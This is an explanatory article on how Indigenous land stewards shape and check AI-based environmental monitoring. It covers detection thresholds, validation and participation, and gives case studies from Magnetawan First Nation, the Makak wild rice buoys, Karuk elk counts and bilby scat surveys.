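# How Indigenous land stewards shape and check AI environmental monitoring

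## How AI environmental monitoring works and where people can shape it

AI environmental monitoring uses machine learning to turn photographs, sound recordings or satellite images into repeated measurements of animals, plants, land and water. A model may count geese in a drone photograph, name a bird from its call or mark where a forest has lost trees. Sensors now produce this material faster than people can review it, and research on automatic analysis has grown quickly. Camera traps, for example, are unattended cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) counted 47 publications on automatic analysis for camera traps alone in 2020 and 166 in 2025.

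Indigenous peoples own, manage or claim many of the places that scientists want to monitor. Indigenous stewardship practitioners, such as rangers, guardians, fisheries officers and elders, already care for these places under their own people's authority. They draw on Indigenous knowledge, which is the knowledge, practices and rules that a people holds about its territory, learns through use and passes between generations. Many also do community-based monitoring, in which local people either help to make repeated observations of the environment or run the whole programme.

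AI monitoring can support Indigenous land stewards or bypass them. In *People-Centric AI for Conserving Biodiversity*, a chapter that the United Nations Development Programme published in December 2025, Beery describes well-funded organisations that install drones, cameras and microphones without free, prior and informed consent. Such consent means people agree before a project starts, without pressure and with full information, and can refuse. How far a system serves a people depends on who decides what it measures, who checks its results and who controls the knowledge and data behind it.

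### From the question to the labels

*From data to decisions* (Gonzalez, August and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard sequence for biodiversity monitoring: needs and ethics, data collection, analysis, indicators, and reporting. An AI system adds labels, a model and a detection threshold. For example, a First Nation in the Canadian forest might consider using camera traps and a model to track lynx on the land where its families trap.

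Someone has to decide what question the monitoring should answer. The trappers may want to know whether they can keep taking the same number of animals, or whether a new road has driven the lynx away. They may also decide they do not want cameras at all. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that a people can set a purpose outside Western resource management, such as upholding the dignity of nature as a relative. An outside partner that chooses the question alone will probably follow its own interests. Beery gives the example of a partner interested in carbon offsets, whose AI may estimate carbon for global markets and leave out the species and land uses that matter to the community. Officials may later shift their priorities too, because they work with whatever information is easy to get.

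The next step is to choose an indicator, a sign of a place's condition that people observe repeatedly. Here it could be the number of separate lynx visits per camera each month. The trappers might prefer tracks in fresh snow, or the number of hares. Gonzalez and colleagues, who point out that Māori communities in New Zealand use indicators that differ from scientific ones, want monitoring standards to accept narrative evidence as well as numbers. Ready-made software narrows the choice. Of the 201 camera-trap studies that Alsini analysed, 62% classified species and only 5% recognised behaviour, so an elder who judges a place by what its animals are doing would find few models to use.

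Deciding where and when to gather data takes both statistics and knowledge of the land. *Integrating traditional practices, livelihoods, and conservation with Indigenous‐led furbearer camera trapping*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to combine them. Indigenous scientists invited non-Indigenous scientists to co-design the study, deciding its goals, methods and uses together from the start. The team divided the area into four forest types and randomly selected grid cells from each. Community scientists then picked active wildlife trails inside those cells and put out 130 cameras between 2018 and 2023. Random selection keeps a team from sampling only the best spots, and choosing active trails avoids placing cameras where they would photograph very little.

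Outsiders working alone can miss the season that matters or choose equipment that cannot record the animal they want to monitor. The heat sensors in most camera traps often fail to register frogs and lizards, whose bodies are close to air temperature. Cameras and microphones also record people. Beery warns that others could use these recordings to watch communities or treat traditional land uses as crimes.

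People then label the photographs. A label records what a person identified in an image, recording or map area, and models are trained or tested on these labels. In the furbearer study, staff and volunteers of Whitefish Lake First Nation identified the species, and second observers checked a random sample. Labellers also decide which categories to use. If the only category is "lynx", later analysis cannot separate a female with kittens from a lone male, even if that difference matters to a trapper. Rare animals are also difficult because a model needs many examples of each. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* warns that rare or cryptic species could become blind spots for this reason.

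### The model and its threshold

Monitoring systems commonly use object detectors, which find and mark things of given kinds in an image, and classifiers, which name each one. Both usually do well on photographs that resemble their training images. Alsini, who searched one database and screened the studies alone, found that modern systems score about 80% to 99% on their own test data. On new sites, seasons or datasets, scores fell by about six to nearly seventy points, and only 62% of the studies had tested for this drop.

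Much of the loss occurs because camera traps stay in one place, so a model can learn to recognize the trees behind an animal instead of the animal. One system was right 96% of the time in the temperate forest where its developers had trained it, but only 47% of the time in semi-arid heathland, which is no better than chance. Developers trained MegaDetector, a widely used model that finds animals without naming the species, on images from many places. It reached 99% precision and 98% recall (both defined below) at the same heathland sites.

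The First Nation in the lynx example could therefore ask for a general model and supply local photographs to adapt it. Alsini found that a few hundred local images per species often restore most of the lost performance. The First Nation would also have to decide who may keep those photographs and the model trained on them. This is a matter of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. If outsiders choose the model by themselves, they may bring one that works well elsewhere but poorly on the First Nation's land.

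The model gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detection threshold is the score below which the software throws a detection away. Moving it changes two quantities:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A true positive is a correct detection, a false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a real case that the model missed. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show a lynx.

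| Threshold | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 90/120 = 75% | 90/100 = 90% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 43 | 57/60 = 95% | 57/100 = 57% |

Accuracy, the share of all photographs that the model sorts correctly, barely reflects the difference: it is 99.6% at the lower threshold and 99.5% at the higher one. A model that never reported a lynx would still be 99% accurate.

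The better threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A community that fears for its last few lynx may accept thirty false alarms and have someone check them. If each detection closes a trapline, the families who use it will want fewer false alarms. Alsini describes a European classifier whose developers let users set the threshold, because the project's partners disagreed about which error mattered more.

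The choice of confidence threshold can substantially change a population estimate. *Confidence Thresholds*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Ecology and Evolution*, reports four abundance estimates from the same camera data. The estimate was 241 animals with no threshold, 181 at a threshold of 0.5, 148 at 0.75 and 117 at 0.8. Manual review of the photographs gave an estimate of 142, so raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.8 moved the result from slightly above the manual estimate to 18% below it. A technician who keeps the default threshold therefore influences the population estimate, perhaps without noticing.

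### The check, the decision and three meanings of validation

Validation means checking whether a result is right and fit for its use. It covers at least three checks, and a system can pass one and fail another.

In computer science, developers usually check a model by holding back some labelled images or recordings from training and counting how often the model's answers match the human labels. The score is reliable only if the test material is properly separated from the training material. Alsini cites a detector that scored 96% in testing, because related images had leaked into both sets, but only 26% in the field. The labels can also be wrong. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, a 2025 study in a European city, compared a bird-sound model with expert identifications and at first counted 14 song thrush detections as false positives. When the researchers listened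 again, they found that all 14 were song thrushes the experts had missed.

It is harder to establish whether a model's output matches what is found on the ground. *Automated Detection of Gibbon Calls From Passive Acoustic Monitoring Data*, also from 2025, describes a deployment in Malaysia and Cambodia where researchers sorted every detection by hand into gibbon calls and noise. In Malaysia 285 of 3,046 detections were noise, and in Cambodia 203 of 1,919, so precision was about 0.9 in both places. They could not estimate recall, because that would have required searching a huge body of recordings for calls the model had missed. Even a perfect count of recorded calls would leave out gibbons that stayed silent or out of range. Outsiders who check only the detections can find false alarms but not missed animals. Someone who patrols the forest may know that the animals are there, and so may be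 the only person able to report what the system misses.

The remaining meaning is acceptance by the people who must act on the result. *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) draws on air pollution projects with residents of Pittsburgh, USA. The scientists wanted rigorous procedures, while the residents wanted evidence they could use. Residents often hoped that AI would determine whether a factory was breaking the rules, but a model could at most identify smoke, and people had to judge whether it was a violation. Acceptance also does not prove accuracy. Hsu and colleagues warn that residents tend to look for data that confirm what they already believe, and that people who helped build a system may overrate its effects.

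After the check, somebody must decide what to do. In the lynx example, the trappers could agree in advance what number of visits would make them rest a trapline and who would hear the result first. If a government agency decides alone, it may blame overhunting for a fall in detections when a camera has failed or the animals have changed their route. Only 26 of Alsini's 201 studies informed a management or conservation decision. In one of those 26, a satellite-linked camera in Gabon sent elephant alerts to ecoguards in a median of just over seven minutes. Somebody must also decide whether to keep a system running. Beery notes that projects that depend on foreign experts and donors may be abandoned when the money ends.

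### Kinds of participation

A project can involve local people at any of these steps and still leave them with little power. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people produce or correct data, often without pay or even without knowing it. Participation as consultation involves people only in short projects or workshops. Participation as justice requires long partnerships with mutual benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes this third kind in stronger terms, as communities helping to decide whether and how to build a model.

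In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) classified participation in AI by its aim. Some projects ask people to help improve an algorithm, for instance by labelling images in a fixed format. Others use surveys, focus groups or co-design to improve the design process, but the organisers still set the limits of the discussion. In collective exploration, the work follows a community's own needs, and the community can discard the tool. Birhane and colleagues found this rare in AI, and added that it takes time and money and that its benefits are hard to measure.

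The two schemes partly overlap. When a ranger labels photographs, Sloane and colleagues would class it as work, and Birhane and colleagues would class it as a contribution to algorithmic improvement. Labelling can be worth doing if the pay is fair and the result is useful, but it gives the ranger no say over the question, the threshold or the decision.

Both papers warn that consultation can make a project look approved without sharing power. Sloane and colleagues call the broader practice "participation-washing" and describe planning workshops, sometimes required by law, in which experts disregard people's recommendations. Birhane and colleagues trace the problem to British colonial rule in Africa, which used local chiefs to give its orders an appearance of consent. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful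 claim that they considered all sides. One question they put to project teams is whether participants can challenge the tool's existence. They also argue that private exercises in participation cannot replace democratic government. By the same reasoning, a workshop with a few rangers cannot replace a decision by a First Nation's own council.

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) collected 131 participatory AI projects and used public documents to record the stages at which people took part. People helped with problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but with model training in only 16 and model development in 9. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and does not treat the collection as a census, so the figures describe only what projects have documented. Still, they suggest that specialists often choose the model and training data, even where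 others help set the agenda.

### Two-Eyed Seeing and the multiple evidence base

People who share decisions still have to work out how to compare a model's output with what practitioners know. Two methods for bringing knowledge systems together originated outside AI and are older than most AI systems in use today.

Elder Albert Marshall of the Mi'kmaw Nation in eastern Canada brought forward the principle of Two-Eyed Seeing, or Etuaptmumk in Mi'kmaw, in autumn 2004, during a project at Cape Breton University to teach Mi'kmaw and Western science side by side. Bartlett, Marshall and Marshall (2012), in *Two-Eyed Seeing and other lessons learned within a co-learning journey*, describe it as learning to use the strengths of Indigenous knowledge with one eye and those of Western knowledge with the other, and using both together for everyone's benefit. People move back and forth between the two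 because which one is more useful depends on the situation. Albert Marshall also saw that some people might be tempted to "just make it up", so he insisted that recognised elders and knowledge holders validate anything presented as traditional knowledge. The university programme helped 27 Mi'kmaw students graduate in science or related fields, but no student had enrolled since 2007, which Bartlett and colleagues blame partly on institutional politics.

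The multiple evidence base approach grew out of international assessments. A workshop report for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, proposed that assessors validate different knowledge systems by different criteria. Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014), in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance*, developed the idea into three phases. The parties first define the problem together. They then set their evidence side by side, with each knowledge system judged mainly by its own standards. Finally, they analyse the combined evidence together and look for gaps. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2017) later described five tasks for such work. SwedBio, a programme at the centre, lists them as mobilising knowledge, translating it, negotiating, synthesising and applying the result.

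Tengö and colleagues contrast this with integration, in which one system takes in parts of another after testing them by its own methods. For example, scientists once tested traditional fishing poisons in a laboratory for use against invasive fish. Tengö and colleagues accept that such tests can be respectful and empowering, but they want everyone involved to help choose the approach. Some scholars object that any combination of knowledge systems can separate knowledge from its context or leave scientists in charge.

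In the lynx example, suppose the model reports a decline and the trappers see none. A scientist who treats the camera count as the standard will conclude that the trappers are wrong. Under the multiple evidence base approach, other trappers and elders would examine the trappers' account, and ecologists would examine the cameras, labels and threshold. They would then set the two findings side by side. The findings might differ because the cameras cover too few trails, or because the trappers range over a wider area and remember more years. If no one finds an explanation, the disagreement stays in the record. Tengö and colleagues warn against pressing for consensus at that point, because it can give the false impression that everyone shares the experts' view, and because a dispute that seems to be about evidence may actually be about policy.

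## Choosing what to monitor with Magnetawan First Nation and wild rice communities

Scientists and Indigenous peoples monitored the environment together long before AI tools were common, but published accounts often leave out who chose the goals. In *A review of Indigenous knowledge and participation in environmental monitoring*, Thompson, Lantz and Ban (2020) examined 79 peer-reviewed, English-language papers from one database, published by November 2019. The papers contained 77 case studies involving at least 82 peoples in at least 35 countries. They named who collected the data in 90% of the case studies, but named who set the objectives in only 55%.

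Indigenous people usually participated by collecting data, alone in 39% of the projects and with researchers in another 48%. They set the objectives alone in 14% and designed the methods alone in 5%.

### Whether power changes the goals

The three researchers, from the University of Victoria in Canada, also asked whether projects differed when Indigenous peoples held more power. They divided monitoring into six stages and weighted each by how much control it gives: 2 for starting the project, 5 for setting objectives, 4 for designing methods, 1 for collecting data, 3 for analysis and 6 for management decisions. Each stage then earned 4 points if an Indigenous group carried it out alone, 3 if the group worked with outsiders, 2 if outsiders acted alone and 1 if the paper did not report who was involved.

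Weighted participation = sum over the six stages of (governance weight × participation score)

The weights add up to 21, so a project whose partners shared every stage would score 3 × 21 = 63. Thompson and colleagues sorted the projects into four groups by score.

| Group | Score | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders run the project and Indigenous people collect data | 23–38 | 20 |
| Indigenous people play some role in design | 39–53 | 18 |
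| Indigenous people play a strong role in design and management | 54–68 | 31 |
| Indigenous people run the project with some outside support | 69–81 | 8 |

Goals differed between the groups. Three of the eight Indigenous-run projects listed exercising Indigenous governance as an objective, compared with only two of the other projects. Biodiversity conservation was an objective in 28% of the outsider-run projects and in less than 15% of the projects in each of the other groups.

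Projects in which Indigenous people had little power mostly tracked only ecological indicators, such as the number of species on grazing land, while Indigenous-run projects more often tracked social indicators as well. Inuit monitors, for example, recorded the body condition of caribou, hunters' success, and how many people in their communities still knew the seasonal cycles.

These differences rest on very few Indigenous-run projects, and the scoring has a flaw. If outsiders carried out all six stages and the paper said so, the project would score 2 × 21 = 42, which puts it in the second group. A project could reach the lowest group only if its paper left out who carried out one or more stages, so that group partly reflects poor reporting. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a people that already governs its territory is probably more likely to run its own monitoring and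 to name governance as a goal.

Indigenous control over monitoring did not always bring influence over management decisions. Projects in which Indigenous people had a strong but shared role were the most likely to report management results, such as harvest limits or closures. For most of the Indigenous-run projects that described outcomes, those outcomes were expected but had not yet happened. Thompson and colleagues suggest that governments may disregard monitoring by peoples whose authority they do not recognise, though they also think researchers may have failed to document how those peoples used their results.

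### From interviews to cameras at Magnetawan

A wildlife programme in Ontario, Canada, shows how a community's concerns can become a monitoring plan. Magnetawan First Nation is an Anishinabek Nation with about 100 residents, east of Georgian Bay. Two highways and a railway cross its 47 km² reserve, and one of them, Highway 69, is due to expand to four lanes.

The Nation's Lands Department already monitored turtles and snakes, which vehicles often killed. Then young hunters reported that they could not find moose and other large mammals where elders expected them. According to an article in The Narwhal, the Nation proposed camera traps to Jesse Popp, an ecologist at the University of Guelph and a member of Wiikwemkoong Unceded Territory. The Nation therefore set the broad goal before the researchers interviewed anyone for the new programme.

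*Weaving ways of knowing in practice* (Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Lands Department helped write the interview questions and suggested whom to approach. The researchers interviewed 17 young adults, elders and knowledge holders, and held a sharing circle with eight people under 18. Together, the participants made up about a quarter of the residents. The interviewers first asked about each person's relationship to the land and whether they got out on it as much as they wanted. Later, they asked which values should guide monitoring and how people would like to see the community give back to the land.

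Kemp then coded the transcripts, marking each passage with its themes. Some themes came from earlier research with the Nation and others from the conversations. Respect, interconnection, reciprocity, collaboration and relationship came up most often. Such words could justify almost any project, so the team looked for examples of what people wanted each value to mean in practice. Respect, for instance, included choosing methods that disturb animals as little as possible. The researchers also identified specific research priorities and matched the programme to them.

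| What participants wanted | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Methods that disturb animals little | Used cameras, which can stay out for months |
| A record of many species for future generations | Covered the whole reserve with 56 camera sites and made a species inventory and monthly maps |
| Evidence about the highways and railway | Tested whether detections of each species changed with distance from each one |
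| Ways for people to see what is on the land | Shared photographs with animal names in Ojibwe and English, and took young people and elders to camera sites |

Before presenting the results to the community, the researchers visited interviewees one by one to check their quotations. Several people who had asked to stay anonymous chose to use their names once they saw the context. The team then held a meal at the community hall where residents looked at wildlife photographs and discussed what the data meant.

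Local knowledge had less influence on where the cameras went. The team laid a grid with one-kilometre spacing over the reserve, aligned it with the highways and railway, and positioned it at random. They could place each camera up to 250 metres from the centre of its cell. Elders and other land users showed the researchers how to reach difficult sites but, unlike the community scientists in the furbearer study, did not choose sites for their animal trails. Cameras on a regular grid probably photograph fewer animals, but the grid suits long-term monitoring, in which the research questions may change.

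The first analysis covered July to December 2021. The cameras detected black bears and foxes more often near the highways and railway, and deer less often. They detected fewer moose near Highway 529, but the researchers found no clear effect on moose from Highway 69 or the railway. The models used the number of detections and did not correct for animals that the cameras missed. After nearly three years of data collection, Terry Jones, a species-at-risk technician for the Nation, told The Narwhal that moose and deer tend to avoid the highways but travel along the railway, where wolves hunt.

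The cameras also photographed a lynx twice. Elders had always known that lynx lived there, but Jones said the provincial ministry would not acknowledge them because of a "lack of documentation". The photographs supplied the kind of evidence the ministry had wanted.

The Nation's priorities also ruled out AI for sorting the photographs. Kemp and colleagues write that the available AI programs would have required releasing photo data publicly, while the team wanted Magnetawan alone to own it. So people labelled the photographs by hand. A tool that ran entirely on the Nation's own computers would have let the team use AI without releasing the data. The team did use an AI service, Otter, to transcribe the interviews, and Kemp checked the transcripts.

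Joint planning affected the programme's purpose. The Nation wants evidence for its talks with the province about the wider highway, including evidence on whether animals need a way over or under it. Kemp told The Narwhal that community members also want railway companies to act, and residents have suggested fences, lights or warning sounds. These are planned uses, and neither account describes a crossing or fence built because of the data.

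The effect on what the team measured was smaller. One interviewee described turtles, chipmunks and birds as spirits whom people are supposed to help. This respect influenced the choice of equipment, but the results are counts and maps familiar to any wildlife ecologist. They include no social indicator, such as how often residents get out on the land, although many interviewees said they wanted to go more often. The pandemic also delayed the interviews, and the cameras were running by July 2021, so the interviews may have confirmed some choices instead of producing them.

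### Building a sensor for wild rice

A project around the western Great Lakes in the United States had to set goals with several Indigenous organisations at once. It concerns northern wild rice, called manoomin in Ojibwe, which grows in shallow lakes and rivers. Ojibwe people harvest it as food, use it in medicine and ceremony, and regard it as a relative. *Makak* (Rothrock, Greenlee and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that manoomin's abundance has fallen by nearly a third in a century. The paper is named after a low-cost buoy that records conditions inside a rice bed. A staff member at one of the partner organisations named the buoy after the Ojibwe word for a container.

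University engineers designed the buoy with the natural resource and conservation departments of two Tribal Nations in Wisconsin, the Lac du Flambeau Band and the Lac Courte Oreilles Band. The other design partners were the Great Lakes Indian Fish and Wildlife Commission and the 1854 Treaty Authority, which provide Tribes with scientific and other expertise to support their treaty rights.

In 2023 the engineers interviewed people who do field science, followed practitioners at work and attended their meetings. One engineer presented a hypothetical sensor to a Tribal wild rice committee, where the audience of 16 included department staff, elders and wild rice chiefs. The discussion turned to threats that the partners already knew about but that few people had measured:

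- brown spot disease, which is related to humidity, rain and wind
- geese and swans that eat the young stalks
- wakes from large boats while the rice leaves are floating
- sudden changes in water level, for example from beaver dams
- sulfate from mines
- the speed of the water

Knowledge of the rice therefore determined what to measure. In Harrelson's *Indigenous-led monitoring protects wild rice in Great Lakes region*, Josiah Hester, one of the project's engineers, gives a similar example from the wider research programme. If an elder remembers that rice did better when floods were milder and came earlier, researchers can test flood timing and size before many other possible causes.

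The buoy also had to suit the partners' working conditions. It had to sit in the rice bed, whereas earlier sensors had usually stood on the shore. It had to last from about April to September and send its data wirelessly. It had to cost less than $1,000, because commercial sensors can cost several thousand dollars each and the partners look after many lakes and rivers.

The first version measured only part of the list. It recorded air and water temperature, humidity, relative water depth and movement that might come from boat wakes. It did not monitor sulfate, water speed or feeding birds, and it could not scare geese away, which some partners had wanted. The engineers treated this as a first step, but the need for cheap, reliable parts had clearly limited the partners' choices.

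### What the pilot changed

The team placed eight buoys in spring 2024, two with each partner, at sites the partners chose. Six returned usable data. The two at Lac du Flambeau never connected to the mobile network, although the provider's maps showed coverage there. Two others stopped after 18 or 19 days. When the engineers returned to one of these, the rice had grown so thick that they could not find the buoy. Animals nested on the buoys and damaged cables. Minnesota state staff tied pink ribbons to two buoys so that boaters would see them.

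The surviving sensors tracked changes well but did not give exact values. One buoy's water levels had a correlation of 0.88 with those from a commercial sensor, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell in exact proportion. The humidity sensor was less useful because it often stuck at 100%, probably from condensation. The motion sensor detected movement, but the engineers could not tell whether boats or wind had caused it.

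The partners then interpreted the data, matching sudden changes in water level to large storms. This gave the engineers a check from people who knew the sites. The partners disagreed about whether they needed the wave and humidity sensors at their own sites. Several had forgotten how to find the data, and one found the graphs hard to understand. Rothrock and colleagues report that all the partners were positive about the pilot, but warn that people who helped build something may be polite about it. So the partners' criticism of the data display is more informative than their praise.

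Partners also suggested new measurements. Electrical conductivity can stand in for sulfate, so staff could use continuous readings to decide when to take a water sample. Light sensors above and below the surface could show how much sun reaches the plants, and microphones could record wildlife. A later project page, also titled *Makak* (Greenlee, 2025), lists conductivity, light and dissolved oxygen among the buoy's measurements and describes solar charging. The team made 21 deployments across Wisconsin, Minnesota and Illinois in 2025.

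Co-design changed this project's goals. The partners' knowledge made monitoring mine pollution a goal for the buoy's second version, and because they needed to use the results, the team also worked on how to display the data. Lac du Flambeau staff asked for a simple dashboard of their own, which the team built and password-protected. McKenna, Buraglia and colleagues (2026), in *Noondawind*, describe a larger platform that Ojibwe partners helped design. It combines environmental data with policy resources for community members and Tribal staff.

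Greenlee writes that working with several organisations produced a buoy system "too general to meet the specific goals of any one organization", and that the team still has to fit it into the four partners' daily work.

Makak did not depend on AI, but the wider programme has tested sensors that do. Hester told Harrelson that the team was working on a sensor that would recognise goose calls and flag a site where many occurred within 45 minutes, as a sign that geese were eating the rice. This would address a threat on the committee's list, but the developers would still need to check whether frequent calls mean more damaged plants, since geese can call without feeding.

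### The cost in time and money

Setting goals together is slow. The university consortium began talking with Ojibwe Tribes in 2019, but Northwestern University and Lac du Flambeau did not complete the first formal agreement on research and data until 2023, and the first buoys went into the water a year later. The wider programme, which has a five-year, $5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, spent two years building relationships. Cabral and Greenlee (2024), who worked on the sensors, write that funding "ebbed and flowed" over the first five years of the partnership. The $1,000 target for a buoy therefore leaves out most of the money and effort it took to produce one.

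The researchers set aside money and time for visits to Magnetawan, including some with no research task. They collected litter and later helped the Lands Department with fieldwork and events. They also paid interviewees an honorarium and offered them tobacco, following Anishinaabe custom. Popp's research group had already worked with the department for several years, so a new team would probably need longer to make the same progress.

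Taking part also burdens communities. Staff in small departments have to attend meetings, test equipment and explain the same concerns to new students as others graduate. Al Mamun and Natcher (2023), in *The promise and pitfalls of community-based monitoring*, found that Canadian communities must compete with one another for a small number of grants, which limits what they can study. A community that depends on such a grant may find it hard to insist on a goal the funder does not share.

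Neither project had a comparison group that built a similar system without co-design, so no one can say exactly what difference the extra time made. The clearest evidence of its effect is the specific decisions that partners changed. Short grants also make some faults harder to find. Greenlee notes that the two seasons of buoy data revealed problems that a short field season would have missed.

### Who speaks for a community

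Both projects worked mainly through official departments. This respects a Nation's own government, but the staff who manage natural resources may not want the same things as harvesters, elders or young people. At Magnetawan the Lands Department suggested the interviewees, so people who disagreed with its priorities may have been less likely to take part. The interviews did include some criticism. Lloyd Noganosh, a participant, said the department should tell others in the Nation's office what it was doing and called for "real transparency". The researchers asked for consent from each participant as well as the department, and invited the whole community to comment on the results.

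The Makak engineers designed mainly for resource managers and other Tribal decision-makers. After the pilot, they interviewed only one or two people from each partner organisation. One organisation said its representatives could not decide on the design of future data platforms by themselves, because that decision belonged to the Tribal community. Partners also asked to meet as a group, which the engineers had not considered, and all four organisations joined an online meeting in December 2024. Rothrock and colleagues concluded that their usual method of collecting feedback from each partner separately may not suit Tribal communities. They now plan to involve more Ojibwe people in designing and placing the buoys, including people who had no part in developing them.

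Published accounts have the same problem of representation. Al Mamun and Natcher caution that the outcomes in their review come from academic researchers, not from the communities involved. Staff from Magnetawan and the Makak partners co-wrote the papers about their projects, but a hunter or rice harvester outside the departments might judge the projects differently.

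## Testing Indigenous survey methods on elk, bilbies and reef fish

The Magnetawan and Makak partners had to agree on what to measure. When Indigenous observers and scientists survey the same animals, people can also compare their results. Four projects in California and Australia offer this kind of evidence, but only one, on bilbies, directly compared two search methods. All four studied wild animals whose true numbers nobody knows, so no method could perfectly check another.

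### Elk counts from a highway

The Karuk Tribe's territory lies along the Klamath River in northern California. Hunting by settlers, fire suppression and habitat loss had removed nearly all the Roosevelt elk there by the 1870s, and state and federal agencies began reintroducing them in 1985. Hunters now take elk every year, so the Tribe needs to know how many there are. *Indigenous Knowledge and Community‐Derived Counts Produce Robust Wildlife Population Estimates* (Connor, Montealegre‐Mora and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Karuk Wildlife Team estimated the number from sightings by people who drive through the elk's winter range.

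Karuk knowledge shaped the elk counts before any statistics were applied. The team's supervisor proposed counting early in the morning along the river, where the elk spend the winter. Staff drove the route on mornings after new and full moons, drawing on what Native hunters knew about how elk use the land through the seasons. These drives inspired the Community Reports Program, which began in December 2018 and asks people who travel Highway 96, beside the river, to report the wildlife they see. Over seven years, 46 people reported 226 elk sightings. They could also share stories and knowledge that are hard to quantify, but none of this went into the population model.

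For the estimate, the researchers used sightings from 22 December 2020 to 1 April 2021, when three elk in the area were wearing GPS collars. That left 28 reports from five people, one of whom made 19. The reported groups ranged from 1 to 50 elk.

Nobody could tell the elk apart, so several reports might describe the same animals. To account for this, the researchers used unmarked spatial capture–recapture, a model designed for animals that can't be individually identified. They placed 15 imaginary survey points along the highway, 1.95 km apart, and assigned each sighting to the nearest one. The model assumes that every elk has a centre of activity and that people are less likely to see it far from there. If neighbouring points have similar counts, the same elk probably account for both. The distance over which counts stay similar therefore indicates how far an elk ranges, which in turn indicates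 how many different elk it would take to produce the reports. Data from the GPS collars provided a starting value for that range. Without it, the model's estimates shifted between different population sizes.

The estimate was 0.56 elk per square kilometre, with a 95% credible interval of 0.32 to 0.96. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true density is in that range. Across the 336 km² study area, that is about 190 elk, with a plausible range of about 110 to 320.

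Connor and colleagues then compared the result with other estimates:

| Data | Type of model | Elk per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Community reports | Unmarked animals | 0.56 |
| Camera traps in the same area | Unmarked animals | 0.57 |
| Scat (droppings) in the same area | Identified individuals | Nearly 1 |
| Camera traps across a much larger summer range | Different methods | 0.07 |

The claim that the counts are "robust" rests mainly on their close match with the camera estimate. This match is fairly weak support, because both estimates came from the same type of model and could be wrong in the same way. That model assumes each elk moves independently, but elk travel in herds. Connor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made both estimates too low, and the scat estimate was nearly twice as high. The model also estimated the elks' range at 907 metres, while the collars had indicated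 about 1,600. The summer estimate doesn't help much either way, since it covers a different season and a much broader area.

The researchers did not know how often people had looked for elk along each stretch of road, so they assumed equal effort everywhere. Because one person made two-thirds of the sighting reports, the pattern of sightings may partly reflect that person's journeys.

Still, 28 sightings produced about the same estimate as a set of camera traps, which is useful for a department with little money for fieldwork. For a hunted herd, an underestimate is also safer than an overestimate. But the study did not compare these drivers with drivers who lacked Karuk knowledge, so it cannot show how much that knowledge improved the counts.

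### Bilby tracks and DNA

The bilby is a burrowing Australian marsupial that has disappeared from about three-quarters of its former range. It comes out at night and lives in remote deserts, so surveyors usually look for its burrows, tracks and scat. Laboratories can identify individual animals from DNA in the scat.

Charles Darwin University's *Stronger together* describes a 2025 study that compared a standardised scientific survey with tracking techniques based on Indigenous knowledge as ways to find scat in the Tanami Desert. The researchers worked with the North Tanami Rangers and Traditional Owners from the community of Lajamanu. Traditional Owners are Aboriginal people with recognised rights and responsibilities for a particular area of Country. Country covers a people's land, waters, living things and ancestors, and the duties owed to them.

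Hayley Geyle, the study's lead author, told the Central Land Council's Land Rights News that surveys based on local tracking knowledge found "a lot more bilby scats" than standard methods did. According to the Charles Darwin University announcement, combining the two gave a more accurate population estimate than either alone. Neither account gives the number of scats or the estimates. Geyle also called the combined approach more precise. Precision is easier to establish than accuracy because researchers can see whether an estimate's range of uncertainty has narrowed, but they cannot measure its error without knowing how many bilbies there are.

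Combining the methods has a statistical advantage, as in the Canadian furbearer study, which mixed random selection with local choice. Trackers are more likely to find several scats from the same animal, which capture–recapture models need. A standardised survey also covers places with few or no bilbies, so researchers do not overestimate the population by assuming the whole desert is like the places trackers choose.

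Martu rangers in the Western Australian desert faced the same choice in a 2016 trial. The Nature Conservancy reported that they were keen to use their expert knowledge to decide where to search instead of working inside random two-hectare plots.

An earlier project near Lajamanu shows in more detail how tracking leads to a population estimate. Geyle, Schlesinger and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling predator–prey interactions in response to planned fire*, surveyed bilbies before and after rangers burned part of the desert in July 2022. They chose ten places where they had found fresh signs of bilbies, either from a helicopter or with the help of *kuyu-pungu*, Warlpiri master trackers. At each place, three or more people spent up to nine person-hours looking for scats, typically by following the animals' tracks. Newcomers could learn from the master trackers first. The searchers judged the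 age of each scat from its colour, smell and any fresh digging nearby, and a laboratory then compared the scats using 39 genetic markers.

Before the fire, they collected 455 scats and matched 245 of them to 26 individual bilbies. After the fire, they collected 197 scats and matched 157 of them to 20 individuals. A capture–recapture model gave estimated densities of 0.95 bilbies per square kilometre before the fire and 0.22 after it.

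The direction of change is clearer than its size. The number of identified bilbies fell by less than a quarter, while the estimated density fell by more than three-quarters. The confidence interval printed for the later density, 0.081 to 0.127, does not contain the estimate of 0.22, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Geyle and colleagues think foxes are the most likely cause of the decline, although some bilbies may have moved away. Good tracking gave the laboratory plenty of material, but the density estimate still depended on the model.

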